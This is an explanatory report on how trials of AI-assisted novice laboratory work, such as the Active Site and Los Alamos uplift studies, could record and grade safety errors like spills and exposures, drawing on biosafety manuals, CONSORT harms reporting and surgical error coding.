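# Measuring safety errors in trials of AI-assisted laboratory work

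## What uplift trials measure and what an accident measure would add

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The organisers randomly assign participants, usually novices, to one of two groups, called arms. Participants in the LLM arm can use the internet and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants in the internet arm can use only the internet. "Uplift" means any extra ability the model gives people.

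Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory for the research nonprofit Active Site, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. The published results show who finished and how far the others got, but very little about how safely anyone worked.

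### Why the trials ask whether a novice can succeed

Until early 2025, AI developers could argue that a model that scored below experts on written biology tests probably could not teach a beginner much. That argument stopped working when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an organiser of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But a high score does not show that a model can help a beginner do the lab work, because someone may read a correct explanation of why a culture is dying and still be unable to keep one alive.

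Early uplift studies involved no laboratory work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compared 100 people with and without a model to find out whether models "could meaningfully increase malicious actors' access to dangerous information". Later studies moved into the laboratory because researchers suspected that information is easier to acquire than practical skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They argue that practical skill is one of the main barriers between a novice and a biological weapon, and they use "real uplift" to mean that an AI system raises an untrained person's skills enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently.

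Uplift trials measure whether beginners finish the work because the worry is about people with bad intentions and no training. If a model supplies the missing skill, more people can do what only specialists could do before. Hong and colleagues therefore gave participants an objective but no protocol, and had them pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Some critics think beginners are the wrong people to study. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first.

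Governments have their own reasons to want the results. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes human uplift studies among its example evaluations, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Trial results also inform estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift.

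### Misuse risk and accident risk

Misuse risk is the risk that someone causes harm intentionally, while accident risk is the risk that someone who means well exposes themselves or others to a hazard. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) covers both, noting that a graduate student or a malicious actor might ask a chatbot how to run a complex experiment, and that either conversation could end dangerously.

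The same result can be reassuring about misuse but worrying about accidents. If a participant never gets the experiment to work, the difficulty of the work has still prevented misuse. The accident risk, however, depends on what happened during the attempts, and ten clumsy attempts may be more dangerous than one clean success. The two risks also overlap, because a malicious novice can have an accident too.

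One trial could nevertheless inform both. Random assignment makes the arms comparable on safety errors just as it does on completion, and the participants and the benches are already there. The participants may even suit the accident question better. Volunteers can only stand in for a malicious actor, whereas a well-meaning beginner who follows a chatbot's advice is very nearly the person whose accidents are at issue. (Nearly, because a trial gives that beginner safety training and supervision, which someone working in a garage would lack.)

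Regulators already pay attention to unintended harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU code, commits companies that sign it to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to a person's health within fifteen. They must report such harm whether the model contributed directly or indirectly, and whatever the user intended. They must also report any patterns they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, such as data on near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not.

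A safeguard against either misuse or accidents does not necessarily help with the other. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. The system first tests its instrument code in a simulation, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the machine. Detecting a request for a dangerous experiment would require a separate check. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may still give a student with a harmless project bad advice about handling cells.

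### Biosafety levels, cabinets and technique

Biologists sort biological agents into four risk groups by the harm they can do. Risk Group 1 agents do not normally make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 2 agents can cause disease, but it is rarely serious and usually treatable. Risk Groups 3 and 4 contain the more dangerous agents.

Biosafety levels and risk groups are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 4, but biosafety levels describe containment (the room, equipment and working practices). The trade publication Lab Manager calls the phrase "we work with a Level 3 organism" a category error. Biosafety level 2 (BSL-2) suits agents of moderate hazard. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, workers at that level carry out any procedure that may produce a splash or an aerosol (a mist of fine droplets) inside a biological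 safety cabinet. Hong and colleagues used a BSL-2 laboratory. Their human cells belonged to Risk Group 2 and had tested negative for human pathogens, and their bacteria and viral vector belonged to Risk Group 1.

Matching the biosafety level to the organism does not account for all of the risk. The standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and recommends that laboratories assess the risk of each protocol. A draft of the WHO laboratory manual adds that actual risk depends on the procedure and on the competence of the person doing it. Competence matters a great deal in an uplift trial, which deliberately selects people who lack it. Hong and colleagues admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

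A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure with an opening at the front for the worker's arms. In the common Class II type, a fan pulls room air into a grille along the front edge so that droplets from the work do not drift out towards the worker. Filtered air flows down over the work surface to keep dust and microbes off the sample, and another filter cleans the air that leaves. A notebook on the front grille, or arms moving quickly in and out, can disturb this flow and weaken the protection for both the worker and the sample. A clean bench looks much like a cabinet to a beginner, but it protects only the sample. It blows filtered air across the sample and, in many models, on towards the worker, who then breathes whatever comes off the sample.

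Aseptic technique keeps unwanted organisms out of an experiment through habits such as using a sterile pipette tip for each transfer, opening bottles only briefly, and not passing a hand over an open dish. Protective equipment, which includes gloves, laboratory coats, eye protection and, for some work, respirators, mainly protects the worker. St. Olaf College's safety page, *Risk Groups*, also advises keeping hands away from the face and covering wounds.

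| Practice | Protects the sample | Protects the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sterile pipette tip for each transfer | Yes | Hardly |
| Clean bench | Yes | No |
| Class II cabinet, used correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Disinfecting the work surface afterwards | Yes, the next one | Yes |
| Eye protection | No | Yes |
| Taking off used gloves before handling a phone | No | Yes |

The same division applies to the word "contamination", which covers two problems that a person can cause separately. Culture contamination means unwanted organisms or cells in the experiment, which harm the sample. Worker or surface contamination means experimental material on skin, clothing or benches where it should not be.

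Beginners are also more likely to learn from lapses that spoil the experiment than from lapses that endanger themselves. A novice who neglects aseptic technique will often find a cloudy flask a day or two later and has a reason to do better, but one who answers the phone with a used glove usually notices no consequence. Weeks of trial and error can therefore teach a novice to protect the cells without improving the novice's own safety habits.

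### Why success is a poor proxy for safety

Cell culture shows how much a measure of task success can differ from a measure of accidents. Cells in a flask multiply until they run out of room. The worker then loosens them with an enzyme and moves some to a fresh flask, a step called a passage. Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task required three passages in a row. Success depended on the number of cells and on viability, the share of cells still alive, which had to be at least 70% at the first passage and at least 85% at the next two. An automated counter measured both in a stained sample.

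A participant could meet all these thresholds even if she scratched her nose with a used glove and mopped up a spill outside the cabinet with a dry tissue, because neither mistake touches the cells. Even sloppy aseptic technique may not affect the result, because many laboratories add antibiotics to the liquid that feeds the cells, and these can suppress bacteria that careless handling lets in. A second participant could work cleanly throughout but fail because he left the enzyme on too long and too many of his cells died. The first participant would score higher in the trial, but a biosafety officer would rank the second higher.

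Success is some evidence of safe work, because a badly contaminated culture tends to fail, so people who finish have probably protected their samples reasonably well. But it is almost no evidence of how well they protected themselves.

Counting only safe completions, in which a person finishes without any safety error above a severity fixed in advance, can change the conclusion of a trial. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. In the internet arm 50 finish, 40 of them safely. In the LLM arm 60 finish, 36 of them safely. The model helped ten more people finish but did slight harm when judged by safe completion, and the number who finished unsafely rose from 10 to 24. Safe completion still misses errors made by people who don't finish, such as a participant who spills material and then gives up, so a trial meant to measure accidents has to record those errors as well.

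### Would AI make errors more or less common?

There are good reasons to expect fewer errors with AI assistance. A beginner with a search engine has to know that a hazard exists before looking it up, while a model can mention it unprompted when answering a different question. It can also explain why a step matters and answer follow-up questions. Better instructions should also mean fewer repeats, and each repeat is another chance to spill something. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, the LLM arm did succeed with fewer attempts. Models' advice is also improving. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of that trial and found consequential mistakes by the mid-2025 models that 2026 models no longer make. Their evidence concerns task advice, such as which DNA fragments to join, and doesn't show whether warnings about handling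 improved at the same pace.

The same helpfulness could also lead to more accidents. Confusion keeps many beginners from starting laboratory work, and so from having accidents there. Hong and colleagues found that people in the LLM arm started more of the tasks and got further into them. Models may also improve novices' knowledge more than their manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports that in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with a model were roughly four times as accurate on computer-based biology questions as those without. No effect that large has appeared in the wet laboratory. A novice who can plan an experiment as an expert would, but still has a beginner's manual skill, seems likely to have an accident.

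The medium of instruction may matter too. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that aseptic technique may be easier to show than to describe. People who read a model's instructions instead of watching someone do the work could miss something they would have learned by watching. Models can also be wrong about the equipment in front of the user. In the Los Alamos study, an early version with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

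A model can lower the error rate and still increase the total number of errors, because the total is the rate multiplied by the hours of handling. Suppose that participants without a model make 2 errors an hour over 20 hours, for a total of 40. If participants with a model make only 1.5 errors an hour but work for 30 hours because of it, they make 45. Neither completion figures nor a count of errors alone can separate the change in error rate from the change in hours.

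### The case for leaving safety outcomes out

The organisers had sensible reasons to concentrate on measuring success. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, and skilled staff were scarcer than money. With 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions, full attendance would have meant nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time. To measure safety errors, somebody would have to watch much of that time, in person or on video, and score it consistently.

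The METR post describes the trial as a direct test of whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. A developer deciding how strongly to guard a model against misuse needs that answer, and how often volunteers touched their faces would not change it. The laboratory is also a doubtful place to study accidents, since the materials are mild and supervisors may step in before an error causes an accident.

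These are strong arguments for keeping completion as the main outcome, but weaker ones for recording nothing else. Romero-Severson and colleagues, though mainly interested in misuse, still recommend noting the number and type of mistakes at each stage, because a pass or fail result explains little about how a model changes what people do. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, reports that trained safety officers already supervised participants continuously. The extra expense would come from turning what supervisors see into data that two people would score the same way. That is probably a small share of $1.9 million if reviewers sample the sessions, and a much larger one if they have to watch them all.

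## What existing wet-lab trials recorded

The Active Site trial gave beginners more time at a laboratory bench than any other published trial of AI assistance. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues examined the participants' results closely, down to single letters of DNA. Their paper contains no count of spills, exposures, injuries or contaminated cultures, and neither does the paper on the much smaller trial at Los Alamos.

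### Who took part and what they could use

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were novices in that the entry rule limited their experience of growing mammalian cells, assembling DNA and running qPCR (a method for measuring how much of a particular genetic sequence a sample contains), but it allowed people who had used a pipette in a teaching laboratory. This earlier experience does little to distort the comparison of completion rates, because the two arms had similar backgrounds. It matters more for accidents, because biology students have probably had a safety briefing before and so may have worked more carefully than complete outsiders would.

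People in the LLM arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 at the start, and GPT-5 became available in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to prevent misuse by blocking dangerous requests and answers. Their absence probably made little difference to the models' advice about gloves or spills.

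Participants in this arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. About 40% uploaded no images to the OpenAI or Google models (the records for Claude did not include uploaded files). When a participant sends only text, the model can't warn about a specific problem the participant doesn't mention, such as a notebook lying on the front grille of a cabinet.

In the internet arm, people could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the organisers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. Four of the 76 later admitted using AI at least once during the study. Everyone in both arms had taken the same four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment.

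### Five tasks and five tests of the product

Each task had a numerical standard for success. The completion rates below are from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | What counted as success | LLM arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Fifteen dilutions of a food dye, each within 5% of its target and varying by no more than 5% between repeats | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | Three passages in a row with enough cells and enough of them alive | 69% | 55% |
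| Molecular cloning | Two plasmids (small rings of DNA) with the intended sequence, in sufficient amount and purity | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | At least 20 billion genome copies per millilitre of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | A valid calibration curve, and an estimate within twofold of the true concentration | 10% | 7% |

Every standard in the table applies to a liquid, a culture or a data file, and none to the way a participant worked.

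The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm, and chance easily explains the difference. Cell culture came closest to showing an effect, with success rates of 68.8% in the LLM arm and 55.3% in the internet arm (one-sided P = 0.059). The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but comparing only those who stayed loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data fit a modest benefit best, but they don't rule out a slight hindrance.

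The organisers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40% on the core sequence, but the actual rates were much lower. Counting safe completions of that sequence would have been of little use as a safety measure, because at most nine people in the whole trial could have scored. Cell culture had 95 completions, 53 in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm. It was also the task with the Risk Group 2 material, so it is the obvious task for measuring safety in a future trial of this kind.

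Testing products made it easier to keep scorers from knowing which arm a sample came from. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms together, and the scorers saw only codes. A tube of DNA doesn't show whether the person who made it used a chatbot. Blinding would be harder in a trial that scored behaviour, because someone watching a person at a bench can often see the screen next to them.

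The product scores may contain some safety information. For each task, Hong and colleagues recorded the furthest step that a participant reached. In cell culture, one of the lowest categories covers people who thawed their cells but never achieved a valid first passage. Participants whose flasks were overgrown with bacteria would fall into this category, but so would those whose cells died from rough treatment or whose samples had too few cells. Readers therefore can't tell from the published categories how many cultures were contaminated.

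On the second day of the trial, the organisers added an easier pipetting standard because so few participants had met the original one, which they needed to do before moving on. After the trial, but before learning which arm each participant was in, the organisers cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value, to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of DNA supplied. A limit on safety errors would also need to be checked against what experienced staff can achieve. If they touch the outside of a cabinet with used gloves twice an hour, everyone would fail a standard of zero, and the results would not show whether the model had any effect.

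### Safety provisions and their side effects

All participants completed online and in-person BSL-2 safety training before study activities began. The trial excluded anyone who could not complete the training or refused to follow the laboratory's safety rules. An ethics board and an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews biological hazards, approved the protocol, according to Active Site. Safety officers watched the sessions.

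The organisers also chose low-risk materials: pathogen-tested cells, harmless bacteria and a virus that cannot replicate on its own. They kept the tasks separate by giving participants ready-made DNA for virus production, instead of the DNA they had assembled, and by using an unrelated RNA in the last task. A mistake in assembling DNA therefore could not carry over into the virus task, though it might in a real project.

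Hong and colleagues left obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, which removed some of the decisions that matter most to safety. A beginner working alone might buy a clean bench, mistaking it for a safety cabinet, and would then have no protective airflow when making later mistakes. Participants could not make that error because the laboratory came fully equipped.

Any responsible trial needs these precautions, but they make it harder to find out whether a model changes how safely people work. Training, for example, can leave little for a model's reminders to improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that untrained beginners with only web pages handle a phone with used gloves in 30% of sessions, and that a model's reminders would cut this to 15%. If training alone cuts it to 6%, the difference between the arms might be 2 or 3 percentage points instead of 15. Training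 can also hide bad advice, since someone who learned last week to open flasks only in the cabinet is less likely to open one elsewhere when the model's instructions don't mention the cabinet.

Supervision narrows the difference in accidents between trial arms because safety officers stop some errors before they cause harm. For example, an officer might prevent a spill by stopping a participant who is about to carry an open flask across the room. If officers did this 40 times in one arm and 10 times in the other, there might be no spills in either arm, and only a count of the interventions would show the difference. Participants may also take more care simply because an officer is in the room.

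The rule excluding people who refuse safety instructions probably turned away very few, but those few would have been the people most like a reckless user outside the trial.

Mild materials could have the opposite effect on behaviour. Participants who know that nothing on the bench can make them ill may be less careful than they would be with something frightening. Illness is also useless as an outcome when the materials are mild, because even the least careful group would be expected to go eight weeks without an infection.

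If a trial under these conditions found no difference in safety between its arms, the finding would apply to trained and supervised beginners. There could easily still be a difference among people with neither training nor supervision. A clear difference would be more informative, because it would have appeared despite the precautions.

### What the organisers recorded about behaviour

The organisers used monitoring software to track how participants used websites and models, including the prompts they typed and the time they spent. Participants kept electronic laboratory notebooks, and a database held attendance, survey answers and task results. On each day that they worked on a task, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire that covers effort, frustration and time pressure.

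Time pressure is perhaps the closest the published results come to a safety measure, since people in a hurry are more likely to make mistakes. Average ratings of time pressure in the last week were 4.1 in the internet arm and 4.0 in the LLM arm, which is weak evidence that the models did not make people feel rushed. The ratings are a very indirect measure of safety, though, because a person who feels calm can still put a used glove in a pocket.

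None of the nineteen tables in the paper counts safety events, and the text mentions no incidents. The tables cover such things as attendance, backgrounds, completion, attempts, timing, workload ratings, the DNA variants that the scorers agreed to overlook, and the internet arm's answers about forbidden use of AI. Hong and colleagues also published an appendix to their preregistration, a statistical analysis plan and their analysis code. Any plan to record incidents might appear there, so the paper alone does not establish what they intended to collect.

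Errors may still have occurred, and someone may have logged them. A laboratory with a biosafety committee and safety officers on duty very likely had a procedure for reporting spills and injuries.

Such a log would still be a poor basis for comparing the arms. Staff tend to write up events that look serious at the time, so they would probably log a spill of cells on the floor but not a hand brushing a face. The two arms also worked in separate spaces, so if the officer in one wrote up every dropped tube and the officer in the other wrote up only injuries, the difference would look like an effect of the model. Because participants chose their tasks and had to pass some before starting others, a fair comparison would also need a record of handling time.

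Even if the number of incidents was zero, reporting it would have let readers estimate an upper limit on the accident rate. If a given kind of accident happens at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. With zero accidents in 22,600 hours, it would therefore be unlikely that the true rate was above 3 in 22,600, or about one in 7,500 hours. The limit for time spent handling material would be looser, because not all of those hours involved handling it.

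The notebooks and chat logs may contain more evidence of safety errors. Participants may have asked a model why a flask had turned cloudy overnight, or what to do after spilling bacteria on a sleeve. Hong and colleagues have already analysed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Searching the same records for spills and contamination would cost far less than a new trial, but it would find only the events that participants noticed and mentioned. It would also favour the internet arm, whose participants had no model to tell about their errors.

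### What the CONSORT guideline requires on harms

Hong and colleagues write that their study meets the requirements of CONSORT 2025. CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist of what to report when publishing a randomised trial. It comes from medicine and dates from 1996. The current version has 30 items. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary by a European clinical research network, lists the assessment of harms among the topics of the seven new items.

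*CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers harms at several points. Authors should explain how they defined and assessed harms, and give the dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms. In the results, they should report all harms or unintended events in each group, and in the discussion they should weigh benefits against harms. Earlier wording covered only "important" harms, so authors now have less room to decide that an event was too minor to report.

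The Active Site paper gives the last day of follow-up and describes the precautions, but it doesn't define a harm, explain how anyone looked for one, or give figures on harms for either arm. Its claim to satisfy CONSORT 2025 therefore seems too strong, at least on harms.

A more charitable reading is that the item seemed not to apply, since a harm in medicine is usually a side effect of the treatment and access to a chatbot has no side effects in that sense. Researchers testing tutoring software might skip the item for that reason. The reading is harder to accept for a laboratory in which participants handle human cells and the "treatment" consists partly of advice on how to handle them. If a model tells someone to do a messy step on the open bench and the person splashes an eye, the splash is an unintended event in the ordinary sense of the words.

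Medical researchers have also struggled to report harms. The CONSORT group published an extension called CONSORT Harms in 2004, but researchers applied it inconsistently. The 2022 update changes thirteen items of the main checklist so that researchers address harms throughout a report instead of in one item. Before the first session, an uplift trial that followed the same approach would decide what counts as an exposure and who records it. Its report could then give a few counts for each arm, such as injuries, exposures, spills outside the cabinet and interventions by a safety officer.

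Full compliance with CONSORT would still leave out most safety errors, because most of them hurt nobody. CONSORT is also a reporting standard, so following it cannot recover data that nobody collected. To learn how safely people worked, organisers have to define the errors before the trial and count them during it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory. The volunteers had to insert DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took about three days. The organisers scored each day as a pass or a fail, mainly by whether bacteria had grown overnight, and a volunteer who failed could try the whole sequence once more.

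Four of the five people in the model group passed all three days, compared with three of the five in the internet group. The researchers then detected proinsulin in samples from three people in the model group and two in the internet group. The groups differed by one person on both measures, and the researchers do not claim a statistically significant effect. One volunteer in each group passed every day but had no detectable product, so the number of successes depends on when it is measured.

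The volunteers completed the safety training that the laboratory required for entry, and observers made sure they followed basic safety protocols. The paper gives no count of safety errors and mentions no incidents.

The researchers list safety first among their criteria for choosing a task, and they apply it to mistakes as well as to the intended procedure. A task is unsuitable if a beginner could plausibly produce something hazardous by getting it wrong, for example by combining two harmless substances that should stay apart. This is stricter than checking that each item in the inventory is harmless, and it suits an accident study well because such a study needs participants to make mistakes.

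They also recommend that several observers take notes independently, and that everyone know beforehand when an observer should intervene. These notes could become safety data with little extra work. Although they advise later trials to record the mistakes at each stage, their own paper presents its results as a grid of passes and fails.

Another of their criteria may help explain why such records are rare. They want outcomes to depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, so they prefer a measured density of bacteria to a note that the yield looked high. Hardly any safety errors can be read off an instrument. Someone has to see a glove touch a face, for example, and decide that it counts as an error. To satisfy both recommendations, a trial would need written definitions so specific that two observers watching the same work would nearly always agree.

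In the pilot, an expert offered help when volunteers got stuck, which would complicate any study of safety. The researchers warn that this makes the internet group's completion figures hard to interpret. The volunteers' behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an expert who comes over to discuss the next step may move a bottle or mention that a tube should stay closed. The expert, as well as the model or the internet, influences what the volunteer does afterwards.

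### Other laboratory studies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests by the institute, a government body, including some in a wet laboratory. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

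These results look more favourable to the models than those of the Active Site trial, but the measures differ. Writing a feasible protocol is much easier than carrying one out. A protocol can also be feasible without any protective steps, since the experiment works just as well whether or not the person doing it wears goggles. A fivefold improvement in feasible protocols could therefore come with better safety instructions, worse ones or none.

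Hong and colleagues mention Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) together with the Los Alamos and British work. They describe such hands-on studies as rare, and as having ten or fewer participants, a short duration, or both. Anthropic wrote its post because it was concerned that malicious actors might misuse its models, and the same concern motivated the two larger papers.

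Injuries are too rare to study well in small trials, but these trials could be very useful for developing a way to count errors. With ten participants, two observers can watch every session, compare notes and find out where their definitions fail before anyone applies the method to 153 people.

The evidence was not much clearer by September 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that the size of the effect may depend on how much users already know. The effect on accidents could also depend on prior knowledge, because experienced workers can recognise and ignore unsafe suggestions more easily than beginners can.

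The table sets the published records of the Active Site and Los Alamos trials side by side.

| | Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | Los Alamos (Romero-Severson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, 77 of them with LLMs | 10 novices, 5 of them with an LLM |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | About three days, with a second attempt after a failure |
| Success measure | Pipetting accuracy, living cells, DNA sequence, amount of virus, RNA estimate | Pass or fail each day, then a test for proinsulin |
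| Completion with an LLM | 4 of 77 (core sequence) | 4 of 5 (all three days) |
| Completion with the internet only | 5 of 76 (core sequence) | 3 of 5 (all three days) |
| Safety precautions | BSL-2 training, safety officers, mild materials, entry rules | Required laboratory training, observers, low-hazard task |
| Safety measure | None in the paper | None in the paper |
| Incidents reported | None, and no statement that there were none | None, and no statement that there were none |

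## Defining and grading a safety error

Neither the Active Site paper nor the Los Alamos paper defines a safety error, so anyone who wants to count errors in the next trial must first write a definition. A workable one is an act or omission that departs from a written safe-practice standard, whether or not harm follows. Under this definition, someone who scratches her nose with a used glove has made an error even if there was nothing on the glove. Observers can also check what they see against a document instead of relying on their own opinion of what a careful person would do.

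Since this definition covers both a misplaced notebook and a splash in the eye, the errors also need grades.

### A ladder of events

Organisers can grade an event by how close the material came to harming someone.

| Grade | Event | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety error | Something else must still go wrong before material can reach anyone | Leaving a notebook on the cabinet's front grille |
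| 2 | Exposure-prone act | The error could bring the worker into contact with material without any further mishap | Touching the face with a used glove |
| 3 | Containment breach | Material leaves the place meant to hold it | Spilling culture on the floor |
| 4 | Confirmed exposure | Someone sees or detects material on the worker's skin, in the eyes or mouth, or in a wound | Culture splashing a bare wrist |
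| 5 | Infection | The worker catches something from the material | An illness that doctors trace to the flask |

An exposure-prone act is also a safety error, so grade 1 is only for errors that don't qualify for a higher grade. A breach can happen without any error, for instance when a flask leaks because it was cracked at the factory. Observers should log that leak as a breach, but not as an error by the participant.

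WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines exposure broadly, to include being close to a harmful agent as well as touching it. Under this definition, a person working over an open flask might count as exposed the whole time, so a trial needs the narrower category of confirmed exposure.

The higher grades are rarer because more has to go wrong. *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020) describes a grading scale that researchers developed from 217 hours of rectal surgery. Of the adverse events, 60.1% had no consequences, 37.1% needed a minor correction, 2.4% needed a major correction or changed the patient's later care, and 0.1% were life-threatening. If laboratory events followed the same pattern, a trial arm with 200 events would have about five serious ones and probably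 no life-threatening ones.

The lower grades are also easier to measure, because an observer can see a glove touch a face as it happens. An infection may take days or weeks to appear, and the worker may have caught it somewhere else. WHO's definition of a laboratory-associated infection includes infections that can only be "reasonably" assumed to come from the work. Most of a trial's data will therefore come from grades 1 and 2, although people care most about grades 4 and 5. It is harder to determine how well the minor events predict the serious ones.

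### From a task to a scoring sheet

The organisers first list the steps of the task. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps to see how far people got, but a safety sheet needs more detail. Their participants also worked out their own methods, so no fixed sequence would suit everyone. It is easier to list the operations that most methods share, such as opening a flask, pipetting, spinning a tube in a centrifuge and discarding liquid.

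A biologist might not think to include phone use on the sheet. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and smartphones, which people in the LLM arm used to reach the models. Anyone who consults a model halfway through a passage has to touch a screen, with or without gloves. WHO advises against using portable devices in a laboratory unless the procedure requires them. A trial of AI assistance does require them, so the sheet has to rely on WHO's fallback advice to cover the device with a physical barrier or decontaminate it before it leaves the laboratory.

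Next, the organisers should write down the safe practice for each operation, using the current American and WHO manuals. University of Montana's *Appendix C* lists BSL-2 practices based on the American manual. Some of the advice is too vague to score, such as University of Montana's instructions to minimise splashes and to use a cabinet "when possible", or WHO's to work "with care and without hurrying". The organisers have to turn each instruction into something an observer can see. For example, "minimise splashes" might become "does not force liquid out of the pipette tip", which WHO also recommends. CDC warns that no single document can identify every combination of risks, so the laboratory's own biosafety officer should check the sheet for gaps.

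The organisers then name the likely departures and grade them. Part of a sheet for cell culture might look like this:

| Operation | Safe practice | Source of the practice | Possible departure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a flask | Open it inside the cabinet | University of Montana | Opens it on the bench | 2 |
| Pipetting | Release the liquid gently | WHO | Forces out the last drop inside a working cabinet | 1 |
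| Consulting a phone | Keep the phone clean or covered | WHO | Scrolls an uncovered phone with a used glove | 2 |
| Spinning cells | Load tubes into sealed cups inside the cabinet | University of Montana | Carries a loose tube across the room | 1, or 3 if it spills |
| Discarding liquid | Decontaminate it before it goes down the drain | WHO | Pours untreated culture into the sink | 3 |
| Leaving | Wash hands first | University of Montana | Walks out without washing | 1, or 2 if the hands touched something contaminated |

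The University of Montana practice on sealed cups is for large volumes or high concentrations, so the organisers would be choosing to apply it more widely. The sheet also needs a separate column for lapses that endanger only the sample, such as reaching over an open bottle. These should be recorded because they cause culture contamination, but they should not be graded on the scale of danger to the worker.

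The organisers should test the grades in a pilot and settle them before the first session. If they wait until they have seen the records, they may, without meaning to mislead anyone, find good reasons to downgrade whichever error one arm made most often.

### How surgeons code errors

Surgical researchers have coded errors step by step since 1998. Their method, Observational Clinical Human Reliability Assessment (OCHRA), is based on techniques that the nuclear and aviation industries use to predict how human error could affect a system. Instead of predicting errors, an OCHRA reviewer divides an operation into tasks and steps, watches the unedited video and records each error.

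The reviewer classifies an error partly by how the surgeon went wrong. In a procedural error, the surgeon omits a step or does the steps in the wrong order. In an execution error, the surgeon does the right step badly, perhaps by pulling too hard. The reviewer also decides whether the error had consequences. A consequential error causes an adverse event or requires a time-consuming correction. An inconsequential error does no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. Tang and Cuschieri treat inconsequential errors as near misses that surgeons can learn from.

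The method yields plenty of data. In 200 gallbladder removals by 26 surgeons, reviewers found 2,242 errors among 38,062 movements, or about one in every 17. The counts also seem to reflect skill. In 32 bowel operations, the median number of errors was 4 for experts, 10 for candidates whom independent assessors passed and 17 for those they failed. But the two groups of candidates did not differ significantly in consequential errors. This is a good reason for a laboratory trial to record errors that cause no visible harm, because consequential errors alone may not distinguish careful people from careless ones.

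OCHRA can also detect the effect of giving people written help. Tang and Cuschieri describe a study of 24 novices in which the median number of errors was 1.51 in operations with a checklist and 3.84 in those without one. A trial could measure a chatbot's effect on errors in much the same way, although a chatbot is a very different kind of help.

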